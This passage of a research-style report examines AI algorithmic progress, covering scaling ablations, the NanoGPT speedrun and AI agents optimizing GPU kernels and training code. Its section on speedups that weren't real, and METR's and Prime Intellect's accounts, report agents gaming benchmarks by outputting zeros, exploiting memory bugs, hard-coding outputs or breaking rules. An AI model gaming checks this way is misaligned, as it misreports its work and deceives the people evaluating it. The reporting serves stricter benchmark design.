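where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants. If two designs have the same α, the better one always saves the same proportion of compute. If the new design has a larger exponent, α′, its compute multiplier grows in proportion to C^(α′/α − 1), where C is the compute the new design uses.

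The modern and retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the four improvements together saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for leading models in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352. Switching to Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training text, gives a further factor of 3.7, and the changes that don't depend on scale give a factor of about 2.6. Together, these changes improve efficiency 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same innovations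 might improve efficiency by a factor of only about 20.

The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in an exponent could change the 352 greatly. The two big changes still supplied most of the total when the team made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* worries that experiments on such small models could miss other changes whose benefits appear only at scale. The study covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out Muon and many techniques in recent Chinese models.

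Tuning could also change the results. The team found very little research on how to scale LSTMs and accepts that better settings might narrow the gap. It cites SGD, a simple optimizer that researchers long considered much worse than Adam for Transformers, until another group found settings that nearly closed the gap. Some of the apparent gain from a new method may therefore come from poor tuning of the old one.

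These results suggest another way hardware limits progress. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips to build larger models, an analyst using Epoch AI's method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the developers had discovered nothing new. This kind of measured progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

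The measured rate also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no efficiency growth relative to ordinary Transformers, but the same models appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly separates advances that depend on compute from those that don't. It argues that earlier estimates based on scaling laws neither measure individual innovations nor allow their efficiency to vary with scale.

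An automated research agent that runs thousands of five-minute experiments will mostly keep changes that help at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change with large benefits at scale may help only modestly in a small test, or even make the model worse. Finding such a change would take large training runs, which require many chips.

### Muon and the transfer of speedrun gains

An efficiency gain is useful to a large developer if it persists at scale, even if it doesn't grow. Gundlach sees no speedrun technique that clearly becomes more valuable as models grow. But the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used one of the techniques, Muon, for models far larger than the speedrun's, which is good evidence that its gain persists.

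According to the partly AI-drafted reader's comment on Byrnes's post, Kimi K2's developers combined Muon with a method that limits attention scores, to keep training stable. The model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 21,000 times as many as the speedrun used in late 2025, without a sudden jump in the loss.

The same comment puts Muon's gain at about a factor of 2 but gives no source. Two developers adopted Muon, which shows that they thought it worth using but not how much compute it saved them. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD stayed roughly constant as models grew, which makes it more plausible that Muon's advantage also stays constant. But their models were tiny compared with Kimi K2.

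Karpathy's nanochat provides evidence about more of the speedrun's techniques. Willison quotes him as saying that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun's repository. Besides Muon, Byrnes mentions value embeddings, which give the attention layers extra information about each token, and skip connections whose strength the model learns. These techniques also helped nanochat's model, which matches the largest GPT-2 and is much larger than the model contestants designed them for.

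Costs give a rough estimate of how much of the speedrun's gain carried over to GPT-2's full size. Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672, or about 195 H100-hours at Gundlach's rate of $3.44 an hour. By January 2026, nanochat needed 24.3 H100-hours, about an eighth as many. The speedrun became about 30 times as fast over a slightly longer period, so on a logarithmic scale, the improvement at full size was about 60% as large as the speedrun's. The comparison is loose because Karpathy judged the two models by different tests and nanochat also gained from changes unrelated to the speedrun.

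Settings that suit only one model are the strongest evidence against transfer across model sizes. Gundlach uses his colleague Zachary Brown's term "scale-specific effects" for tricks that work at only one size, such as a particular adjustment to the learning rate. In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues had to choose the learning rate as a function of model size, because the best value changes as the model grows. A contestant who finds the best learning rate for a model with 124 million parameters has therefore learned little about the best rate for a model a thousand times larger.

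The speedrun's maintainer takes a similar view. METR asked him to review a set of changes that AI agents had proposed, many of which adjusted the lengths of training stages and attention windows. He called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought most would be acceptable in the contest but "less useful for helping out on other models".

A method for finding such settings can still transfer to larger models. A developer who knows that the best learning rate changes smoothly with model size can tune a few small models and predict the value for a large one, and agents could repeat this procedure at every new scale. The gain would be limited to keeping the settings close to their best values, which Byrnes thinks developers have mostly managed anyway.

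The medium track tests whether techniques transfer from a model with 124 million parameters to one with about 350 million. Gundlach finds that contestants made most of the progress on this track in essentially one step, by scaling up the techniques from the main track. Total gains on the two tracks look very similar, though slightly larger for the smaller model. This is encouraging, but the medium model is only about three times as large and trains on the same kind of text, and some of the same people tuned it.

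Jordan's test with 1.5 billion parameters covers a larger jump in model size. The saving was 2.5-fold, compared with 3.5-fold on the small model, so about 73% of the gain carried over on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach also reads the loss curves in the repository as showing similar gains at both sizes, though slightly larger ones for the small model. But the record time has fallen by another factor of almost nine since Jordan's test, and many of the later changes are small adjustments, the kind that seem least likely to transfer.

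Gundlach also compares the speedrun with the ablation study. Averaged over the seven years since GPT-2, the speedrun's FLOP gains are 1.61-fold per year. For models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the study implies 1.58-fold per year between 2012 and 2023. He calls the match suspiciously close, and the estimates agree less well over the years they both cover. Between 2019 and 2023, the study predicts a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. He thinks some speedrun techniques may not scale and contestants may have tuned too closely to the benchmark, but also that the study probably missed some innovations.

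Timing also explains some of the mismatch. Contestants achieved the 27-fold FLOP gain in two years, or about 5.2 times a year, partly by applying existing research. The rate of 1.61 spreads the same gain back to 2019, on the assumption that researchers found the underlying ideas at a steady pace. Neither rate measures how quickly developers of large models could make similar gains. Those developers adopted many of the older ideas years ago, so the smaller set of contest inventions from after January 2025 is the most relevant to them. Few of those inventions have been publicly tested on a large model.

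## What AI agents have gained on single kernels

Agents can test a new kernel without training a model. Their reported gains range from a few percent to 17-fold, and much of that spread comes from the choice of comparison, which may be the chip's limit, existing code or a whole training run.

### How an agent optimizes a kernel

The agent starts with a slow kernel, or with ordinary PyTorch code for the operation, and proposes a change. A compiler translates the new code for the chip, and if that fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. A test program then runs the kernel on random inputs and compares its output with that of a trusted version. If the outputs match, the program times the kernel, and a profiler records how it spent that time, including how much data it moved and how long the arithmetic units were idle. The system keeps the fastest correct versions and starts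 the next round from them.

*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. A planner agent reads the profile and suggests one change, an executor agent writes the code, and a summarizer agent records which changes helped so that the planner can use them later. In each round, the system takes six versions of a kernel, makes 12 plans for each and tries each plan twice. This produces 144 new kernels a round, or about 2,300 over 16 rounds. In one case, the profile showed heavy memory traffic and mostly idle arithmetic units. The planner found that the kernel rearranged the same block of a matrix on each of a loop's 16 passes, and suggested doing it once before the loop.

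*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that arranges its attempts as a tree, so it can go back to an earlier version when a line of changes stalls. The system scores each kernel by its speedup over compiled PyTorch code and gives any kernel with wrong output a zero.

### How close agents get to the hardware limit

Zhang and colleagues tested AccelOpt on 14 kernels, nearly all from Transformer language models. They used the roofline model to calculate the minimum possible running time for each kernel. A Trainium core has separate engines for matrix multiplication and for other arithmetic, so the minimum is the longest of three times: moving the inputs and outputs once, doing the matrix multiplications, and doing the other arithmetic. They divided this minimum by the measured time to get a percentage of peak.

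| Kernel | Before | After | Largest speedup left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14, Trainium 1 | 49% | 61% | 1.64× |
| Average of 14, Trainium 2 | 45% | 59% | 1.69× |
| Mamba block | 28.4% | 54.6% | 1.83× |
| RoPE (encodes word order) | 21.1% | 29.6% | 3.4× |
| Convolution from a Stanford course | 9.5% | 48.8% | 2.05× |

At the averages before the agents' optimizations, the headroom for speedup was 2.04 times on Trainium 1 and 2.22 times on Trainium 2. The agents used about a third of it, measured on a logarithmic scale.

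The remaining factors overstate what further search could gain. On one kernel, AccelOpt stopped making progress after the seventh round, at about 82% of peak, although it kept trying quite different approaches. Another kernel started at 83% and barely improved. Human engineers' best matrix multiplication and attention kernels on the H100 level off in about the same range. A third kernel hardly improved because one dimension of its matrices was 64 numbers long, half of what the matrix engine takes at once. This made the engine hard to fill, so the calculated limit was probably out of reach.

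AccelOpt can also be compared with human engineers on two of the kernels. Amazon's tutorial gives three versions of the Mamba kernel, the best of which reaches 52.7% of peak. AccelOpt started from the slowest version and ended 1.04 times as fast as the best. It made the RoPE kernel 1.4 times as fast as Amazon's sample code. But Amazon's versions were teaching examples, and its engineers might have done better on a kernel that mattered more to them.

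*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar measure for Nvidia's chips. It takes 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and calculates a hardware limit for each on the B200. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a reference baseline and 1.0 if it reaches the limit. Nvidia's own agent had a median score of 0.732. The score depends on the baseline as well as the limit, so it isn't a percentage of peak, but it shows that on a typical problem the agent beat the baseline and fell short of the limit. The team also found that a kernel's speedup over existing code was a weaker guide than this score to how much of its headroom it had used.

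### Multiples over existing code

Most published results are still speedups over existing code. The usual test is KernelBench, in which a model gets PyTorch code for an operation and has to write a faster kernel. In February 2025, METR reported a speedup of 1.81 times for its KernelAgent on a filtered version of the benchmark. More recent averages vary widely. For KernelBench's second level, where each problem combines several operations, *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists average speedups on A100 chips of 1.22 times for one system and 2.69 times for another.

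Some of these multiples mainly reflect a slow baseline. PyTorch doesn't fuse operations by default, so an agent can gain a lot by fusing them, but PyTorch's own compiler can often do that too. In one test in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026), the compiler cut the time for a table lookup from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds. A hypothetical agent-written kernel that took 0.061 milliseconds would be about three times as fast as uncompiled PyTorch but slower than the compiler's version. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) cites earlier work in which kernels straight from a language model often failed to beat compiled PyTorch.

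If a new kernel is m times as fast as the old one for the same work, the old one ran at no more than 1/m of the hardware limit. Meta reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times with KernelEvolve. The highest was for the backward pass of a normalization step on MTIA, Meta's own chip, so the old code ran at about 6% of the limit or less. The new kernel might run at 100% of the limit, which leaves nothing to gain, or at 20% if the old one ran at 1.2%, which leaves another factor of five.

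Agents gain less over code that specialists have worked on for years. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote attention kernels for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations without using any of Nvidia's kernel libraries. The kernels were 1.10 times as fast as the fastest alternative on Hopper and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell. On Blackwell, Nvidia's cuDNN library was the fastest alternative in 92 of 124 test cases, and it was still faster than the agent's kernels on some important types of workload.

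The agent had started from slow, general-purpose kernels, so comparing its result with that starting point would have given a far larger number. The 1.07 reflects both the agent's skill and how little room for improvement specialists had left on these kernels.

### Speedups that weren't real

Some of the largest speedups came from kernels that skipped the computation. A kernel passes KernelBench's correctness check if every number it outputs is within a fixed tolerance of the correct value. For 16-bit arithmetic, the tolerance is 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues found that on 4 of the 60 problems they used, every correct value is smaller than the tolerance, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. One of these problems is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, where a typical correct value is about 0.0000025.

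One kernel in their own results scored a 283-fold speedup while writing only 0.3% of the output. They looked into it only because the number was physically impossible. The operation has to read and write 1.6 billion 16-bit numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes in total, which takes about 4 milliseconds at the 1.5 trillion bytes per second they consider achievable on an A100. A real 283-fold speedup would require the old code to have taken more than a second. If the other 55 kernels in a set of 56 showed no gain, this result would raise the average speedup from 1 to 6.

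Smaller errors are harder to notice. Another kernel applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. It recorded a speedup of 1.741 times, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. Checking results against a hardware limit would expose the first kernel but probably not the second. A relative error test, like the one AccelOpt uses, catches both.

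Other loopholes came from how the benchmark handled memory. *Kevin* (2025) describes a bug that gave the new kernel the same block of memory where the trusted version had just stored its output. A kernel could compute only part of the output and still pass, because the correct values for the rest were already there.

The best-known case of inflated speedups is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a follow-up study found kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, some of which hard-coded the expected outputs. Without the contaminated tasks, the average speedup across two levels of KernelBench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

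Newer benchmarks have stricter checks. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for gaming the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares kernels with a faster PyTorch baseline and adds hidden tests. After both corrections, 453 kernels from five models still appeared faster than PyTorch. A review of these kernels by two language-model judges led to six confirmed cheats (1.3%). Most of the speedups that pass such checks are therefore probably real, though the judges may have missed some cheats.

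### The effect on a whole training run

Google's AlphaEvolve is the clearest case in which a company reports both a kernel's speedup and the effect on training. Gemini models write variations of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting points for further variations. Google applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel splits a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses the tile size, which can't make the output wrong because the mathematics stays the same.

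Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and the white paper of the same name both report that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The white paper explains that the 23% is an average improvement over an expert-designed rule. Google collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them to search for a new rule and tested that rule on the other half.

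By Amdahl's law, the share of training time saved is p × (1 − 1/s), where p is the kernel's share of the time and s is its speedup. With a saving of 0.01 and s = 1.23,

p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

so the kernel took about 5% of the training time. If "23% faster" means that it took 23% less time, the share is 4.3%. And if Google rounded the saving to the nearest percent, the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5% on the central estimate. Since matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, other kernels must have handled most of it.

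AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% and the code around it by 15%. Both gains were for one setup of a model that Google runs on GPUs for users, so they didn't shorten training.

Google hasn't published larger figures for Gemini since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, covers chip design, data storage and other uses but gives no new figure for training time. A Google Cloud page for customers repeats the 23% and 1% figures. Google may have made further gains without publishing them.

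The 2026 report also describes a much larger gain at another company, the payments firm Klarna, which used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Klarna's code may have had more waste to remove. But the model's quality also improved, which a faster kernel wouldn't explain, so at least some of the changes probably went beyond kernels.

Agarwal and colleagues measured where real programs spend their time. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on A100s, 64% of the time went to library kernels that they class as already optimal, mainly matrix multiplication and attention. The optimizer took another 18%, and it already ran about as fast as memory bandwidth allows. It has to move about 88 gigabytes per step, which should take 59 milliseconds at the achievable bandwidth, and it took 56. Operations that an agent might improve took 16% of the time.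 If those took no time, training would be 1.19 times as fast.

A realistic gain is much smaller. On KernelBench's single operations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat the fastest existing code on 22 of 56 problems, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. At the same success rate, the training run would take about 1.2% less time. The paper's table gives 2.4%, apparently because it uses the higher success rate and speedup the team measured on kernels for recommendation systems.

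These estimates assume that nobody can improve the library kernels, but AlphaEvolve sped up Google's matrix multiplication kernel by 23% after Google's experts had tuned it. The A100 is also an old chip with mature libraries, so agents may find more to improve on a newer one.

### New chips and neglected kernels

Agents may matter most for kernels that no expert has had time to tune. According to *KernelEvolve*, an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for one type of chip, and Meta needs thousands of kernel variants. At two weeks each, a thousand kernels would take one person about 40 years. New chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make much of the old work obsolete. Meta says its system cuts the time per kernel from weeks to hours.

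Model fees are small too. Using open models, AccelOpt made the 14 Trainium kernels 1.235 times as fast on average for $139, or about $10 per kernel. Repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 for a better kernel gave a similar speedup for $5,807.

Sometimes a new kernel also makes a chip usable. Meta's advertising models rely on more than 200 operations that prepare their input data, and if one of them has no version for a new chip, Meta may have to run that stage on separate servers. In one example, this raised the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. An agent that writes the missing kernel lets the company move the whole model to the new chip. The example comes from serving advertisements, but a company that trains models could also gain usable compute this way. Measurements of speedup over old code wouldn't include that gain.

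The gain on each chip still has the same kind of limit, though. AccelOpt's starting kernels were no closer to peak performance on Trainium 2 than on Trainium 1, so the agents had to optimize them again.

There is little evidence yet that agents get better at optimizing kernels by doing this work. AccelOpt's record of past successes cut the cost of a search by 16–17%, but given enough attempts, the best kernels were no faster than those found without it. Zhang's (2026) blog post about the project, *AccelOpt*, describes an attempt to train two smaller models on about 18,000 pairs of slow and fast kernels from these searches. After training, the larger one matched or beat the starting kernel on 66 of 150 problems, up from 26. But the average speedup on those problems was 4%, and the model produced fewer correct kernels overall. Zhang concludes that nobody on the project has found an effective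 training recipe yet.

AccelOpt also works only on kernels that run on a single core. An agent can reduce the time chips lose to communication only if it can change the program around the kernels.

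## What AI agents have gained on whole training programs

An agent that can edit a whole training program can change the optimizer, the schedule, the architecture and the communication between chips, as well as the kernels. The gains vary even more than they do for single kernels. In a test at Anthropic, a model made training code about 52 times as fast. METR let agents spend up to $10,000 each on the NanoGPT speedrun, and the best one cut the training time by about 1.5%.

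### How much the starting code explains

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs with each model release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic calls this part of Claude's work superhuman, but adds in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved and isn't a real-world training speedup.

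If code became 52 times as fast while doing the same arithmetic, it had originally been using at most 1.9% of its machine's capacity. The speedrun's first program already ran at about 35% utilization, and METR's agents started from a version about 32 times as fast.

The two tests can be roughly compared by how much a person gains per hour of work. On the recent speedrun, a 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, so four to eight hours would gain 0.25–0.5%. On Anthropic's test, the same amount of work gives a fourfold speedup, equal to about 138 successive 1% cuts in running time. An hour of skilled work therefore achieves roughly 280 to 550 times as much on Anthropic's starting code as on the speedrun.

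The agents' results look much more alike when converted into human hours. A factor of 52 is about 2.85 successive factors of 4, so a person who kept up the same pace would need 11 to 23 hours. A gain of 1.5% on the speedrun corresponds to about 24 hours. The first estimate is probably too low, because a person would slow down as the easy improvements ran out. The two tests also used different models. Still, differences in the starting code could account for nearly all of the gap between the 52-fold and 1.5% gains.

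One of the tasks Recursive gave its system comes from autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which agents try to train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one GPU. METR lists the speedups that autoresearch found for nanochat among the public cases of agents contributing to AI research on their own. After Karpathy's single overnight run, several dozen people and hundreds of their agents kept improving the program together. Recursive removed some minor cheats from this group's best version and measured a loss of 0.9372 bits per byte of text. Its own system reached a lower loss, 0.9109. The group's version also needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match Karpathy's overnight result.

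On the older and more heavily optimized speedrun, the same system cut the record by only 2.8%. Recursive also tried the autoresearch task from a weaker starting point, a plain Transformer with a standard optimizer. The loss fell substantially, from 1.059 to 0.9344, but the final model was still worse than the one the system had reached from Karpathy's starting code.

The two headline results differ in other important ways. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's test runs on a machine with ordinary processors, while the speedrun uses eight GPUs that have to exchange results. A 52-fold speedup is obvious immediately, but an agent has to run a program many times to confirm a 1% gain. If Anthropic's correctness checks require the code to produce nearly the same numbers as the original, most of the 52-fold speedup must come from performing the same operations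 faster. The speedrun also lets agents reduce the number of operations.

### METR's runs from record 78

METR ran six models as agents, all starting from the program behind record 78, which took 85.56 seconds in March 2026. Each agent could run experiments in parallel on four machines with eight H100s each. Earlier trials had used one machine, and with four the agents spent their budget for model fees about twice as fast and seemed slightly more ambitious. A run lasted up to five days and could cost up to $10,000, including chip time. Agents often stop early, so the software running them prompted them to continue until they had used a large number of tokens.

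Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR put the clock and the loss calculation in files the agents couldn't edit. The agent's program returned only its predictions. The protected code also checked that the model was untrained before starting the clock, which stopped agents from supplying one they had trained beforehand.

Noise was harder to deal with. If an agent tries 650 variants, about as many as GPT-5.5 produced, and none is actually faster, random timing errors with a standard deviation of 0.3% will still make the best one appear about 0.9% faster. The agents could repeat their measurements and were told to confirm promising programs with eight runs, but their scores still overstated progress.

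METR therefore reran every program that had seemed to set a new best, along with the top three for every $500 spent, more than 40 times each. In the reruns, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 still showed a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. By comparison, speedrun contestants cut the official record by 6.8% between record 78 and early June.

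The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the main changes by the two best agents:

| Agent | Change | Estimated gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share for the long-text stage | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention window in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the schedule's end until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
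| Opus 4.8 | Longer attention window in the extra steps at the end | 0.1% | Accept, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Fix for occasional memory failures | about 0 | Reject, no impact |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging recent values of the output layer for the final test | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing large layers when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster data loading | 0.4% | Accept, good |
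| GPT-5.5 | Freezing some small parameters for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Accept, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | More steps at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Accept, less general |

The gains in the table come from the agents' own scores, so they add up to more than the confirmed totals. The maintainer would accept seven of the ten changes. METR estimates that these seven supplied about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

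Opus 4.8's shorter schedule cut about 60 of 1,450 steps, or 4%, but saved less than 1% of the time, probably because more of the remaining steps fell in the long-text stage, where each step takes longer. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's data-loading improvement, which it found by profiling the time per step, much as a human engineer would. He rejected the two brittle changes because they fitted the exact loss target too closely, though he considered late freezing a reasonable technique in itself.

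### The budget at which people become the better buy

A 1.5% gain is hard to judge without knowing what it would have cost to get it from a person. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is. If g(x) is the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars, and a human gains 1% for every $2,500, the horizon X satisfies

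g(X) = X / 2,500

The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which corresponds to a 1.3% gain, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. It was zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and between $600 and $3,300 for the other two models.

The two curves cross because the agents' returns fall faster than the human's. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped finding improvements after little spending. The newer models kept finding them, but their gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 adds only as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. A human's second $2,500 adds about as much as the first.

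These horizons depend heavily on the human price, which is a rough estimate. At $1,000 per 1%, METR puts the horizon at $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. At $10,000 per 1%, it rises to $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. The newer models have higher horizons than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 at any of these prices, but the dollar figures alone are weak evidence of how much research an agent can replace.

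An agent's horizon can differ from the amount of money it saves. Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and then nothing. Its horizon is $2,500 if a human needs that much to reach the same 1%. A sensible company would stop paying the agent after $500 and hire a person for the next gain, having saved $2,000. METR defines this saving more generally by the point at which another dollar buys the same improvement from the agent as from a human.

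An agent that beats a human with the first $1,000 of spending may not win again with a second $1,000, and METR's apple-picking model explains why. In this model, an agent can find only some types of improvement, like a fast picker who can't reach the higher branches. Once it has found the improvements within its reach, running it again doesn't help much. A human works more slowly but can find more types of improvement.

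The model implies that earlier human work shouldn't change how an agent compares with a human, while earlier work by agents should. The similar human-hour figures for Anthropic's test and the speedrun fit the prediction about human work, but the support is weak because they are two rough estimates from different models. Record 78 already contained some improvements by agents, so METR expected smaller gains than on a program that only people had optimized.

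In this model, the agent's ability sets the ceiling. A better agent might find harder optimizations on the same chip, and results from different AI models do differ in this way. A chip's peak throughput stays the same whichever agent writes the code.

METR calls its own setup inefficient. Agents had the four machines available all the time, ran many experiments they probably didn't need, and spent about 70–90% of the money on compute. A better setup would make each gain cheaper. But if an agent's total gain stays at 1.5%, its horizon can't exceed $3,750 even if the agent costs almost nothing, because a human could achieve the same gain for that price. Opus 4.8 was already close to that limit, so finding more improvements would have raised its horizon much more than finding the same ones more cheaply.

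The experiment also tested agents working alone. METR thinks people and agents might do better together than either could separately, and its runs don't rule out a large gain from working together.

### Longer runs and newer models

In 2025, agents had trouble even repeating known improvements. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the program behind one speedrun record and asked them to match the next one. They did this for 19 of the contest's early records and scored the share of the speedup that the agent recovered:

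share recovered = (t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ is the old record, t₂ is the next record and t′ is the agent's time, so an agent that matches the new record scores 1. In some versions, the agent also received pseudocode, a description of the change or a short paper explaining it. Agents built on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini struggled to match the records even with detailed hints.

Repeating the test with newer models would be less informative because they may have memorized the later records. When METR first tried starting agents from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one. Both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could list specific later records when asked. METR found no sign that any of the models knew the records after 78, so it considers the gains from starting at record 78 genuine discoveries.

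In Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment, two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, searched for about two weeks on idle chips. They worked on the optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. *experiments autonomous speedrunning* lists 3,225 steps as the best public record when they began. The agents beat that, people overtook them with 2,990, and Opus then reached 2,930.

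This lead of 60 steps, or 2%, came after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 hours. At $3 an hour, that chip time would cost roughly $42,000. The track also doesn't measure how long each step takes, so the percentage saving in a timed run could be smaller.

The agents had help with this work. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. Claude spent about 22 hours of its first run idle because it had decided it was finished. Its final program relied on Contra-Muon, a contestant's new variant of Muon, which it found only because a restart made it look at the public entries again. A late round of removing components and retuning settings then cut about 20 steps, because some of the components the agent had added were hurting performance.

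By August, newer models were doing much better without internet access. Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times on machines with eight H200s, and some runs lasted more than a week. Every run started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps under the test's statistical rule, while the best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record |
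|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%. The two best agents from METR's experiment finished well behind it, so a gain of 1.5% probably understates what the strongest agents could have done on the timed track by then. But nobody had tested that. The 3,290-step program was also a much easier starting point than record 78, because contestants had already shown how to remove a fifth of its steps.

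Even the best agent, Fable 5, slowed down, cutting 280 steps in the first 24 hours and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect also launched at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, which favors lucky runs. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps over Opus 5 is too large to be due to variation between runs alone.

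Agents did less well in Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, where they had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100s and no internet access. According to Prime Intellect's summary, they recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

### New ideas or better settings

Agents mostly recombine known methods and tune their settings. In METR's experiment, GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants were largely different combinations of a few settings, such as how long to extend training and how quickly to average the weights.

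Prime Intellect tested directly for new ideas in one phase of the May experiment, where every idea had to pass a check that it wasn't just a known method or a change of settings. The agents proposed a broad range of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. They may have rejected some methods that would have worked, because they didn't always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer.

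The stronger models in August tested ideas more carefully. They repeated borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could find no more gains from changing single settings, it tried pairs of changes that each made training worse and found some that helped together. A late retest of this kind saved 31 steps. In 42 of the runs, agents discovered that losses varied slightly when they repeated a run with the same random seed, but much less than between seeds. They could therefore detect smaller improvements without extra compute by comparing two programs on the same seed.

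Better testing still produced no fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that the winning changes all resembled published ones, and that almost every model arrived at similar ideas. It can't tell whether this reflects the speedrun's narrow rules or a limit of the models.

In one attempt, Kimi K3 made an approximation in the Muon optimizer more accurate, but training got slightly worse. Muon is supposed to give every direction in a parameter update a similar strength, though the approximation it normally uses leaves those strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 built a small simulation and found constants that kept them between 0.98 and 1.00. In an actual training run, the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890.

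Recursive's system made a wider range of changes. Its best autoresearch programs altered the architecture, attention, optimizer and compiler settings. Recursive attributes one of the largest gains to a richer way of storing short stretches of recent text. This method extended the starting program's existing value embeddings, so it was at least partly an adaptation.

By March 2026, agents shared credit with people for four official speedrun records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate rather than as inventions. Only a third of the later records were inventions, so even if agents invented at the same rate, four records would contain no invention about 20% of the time. For one of the four, a system called Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

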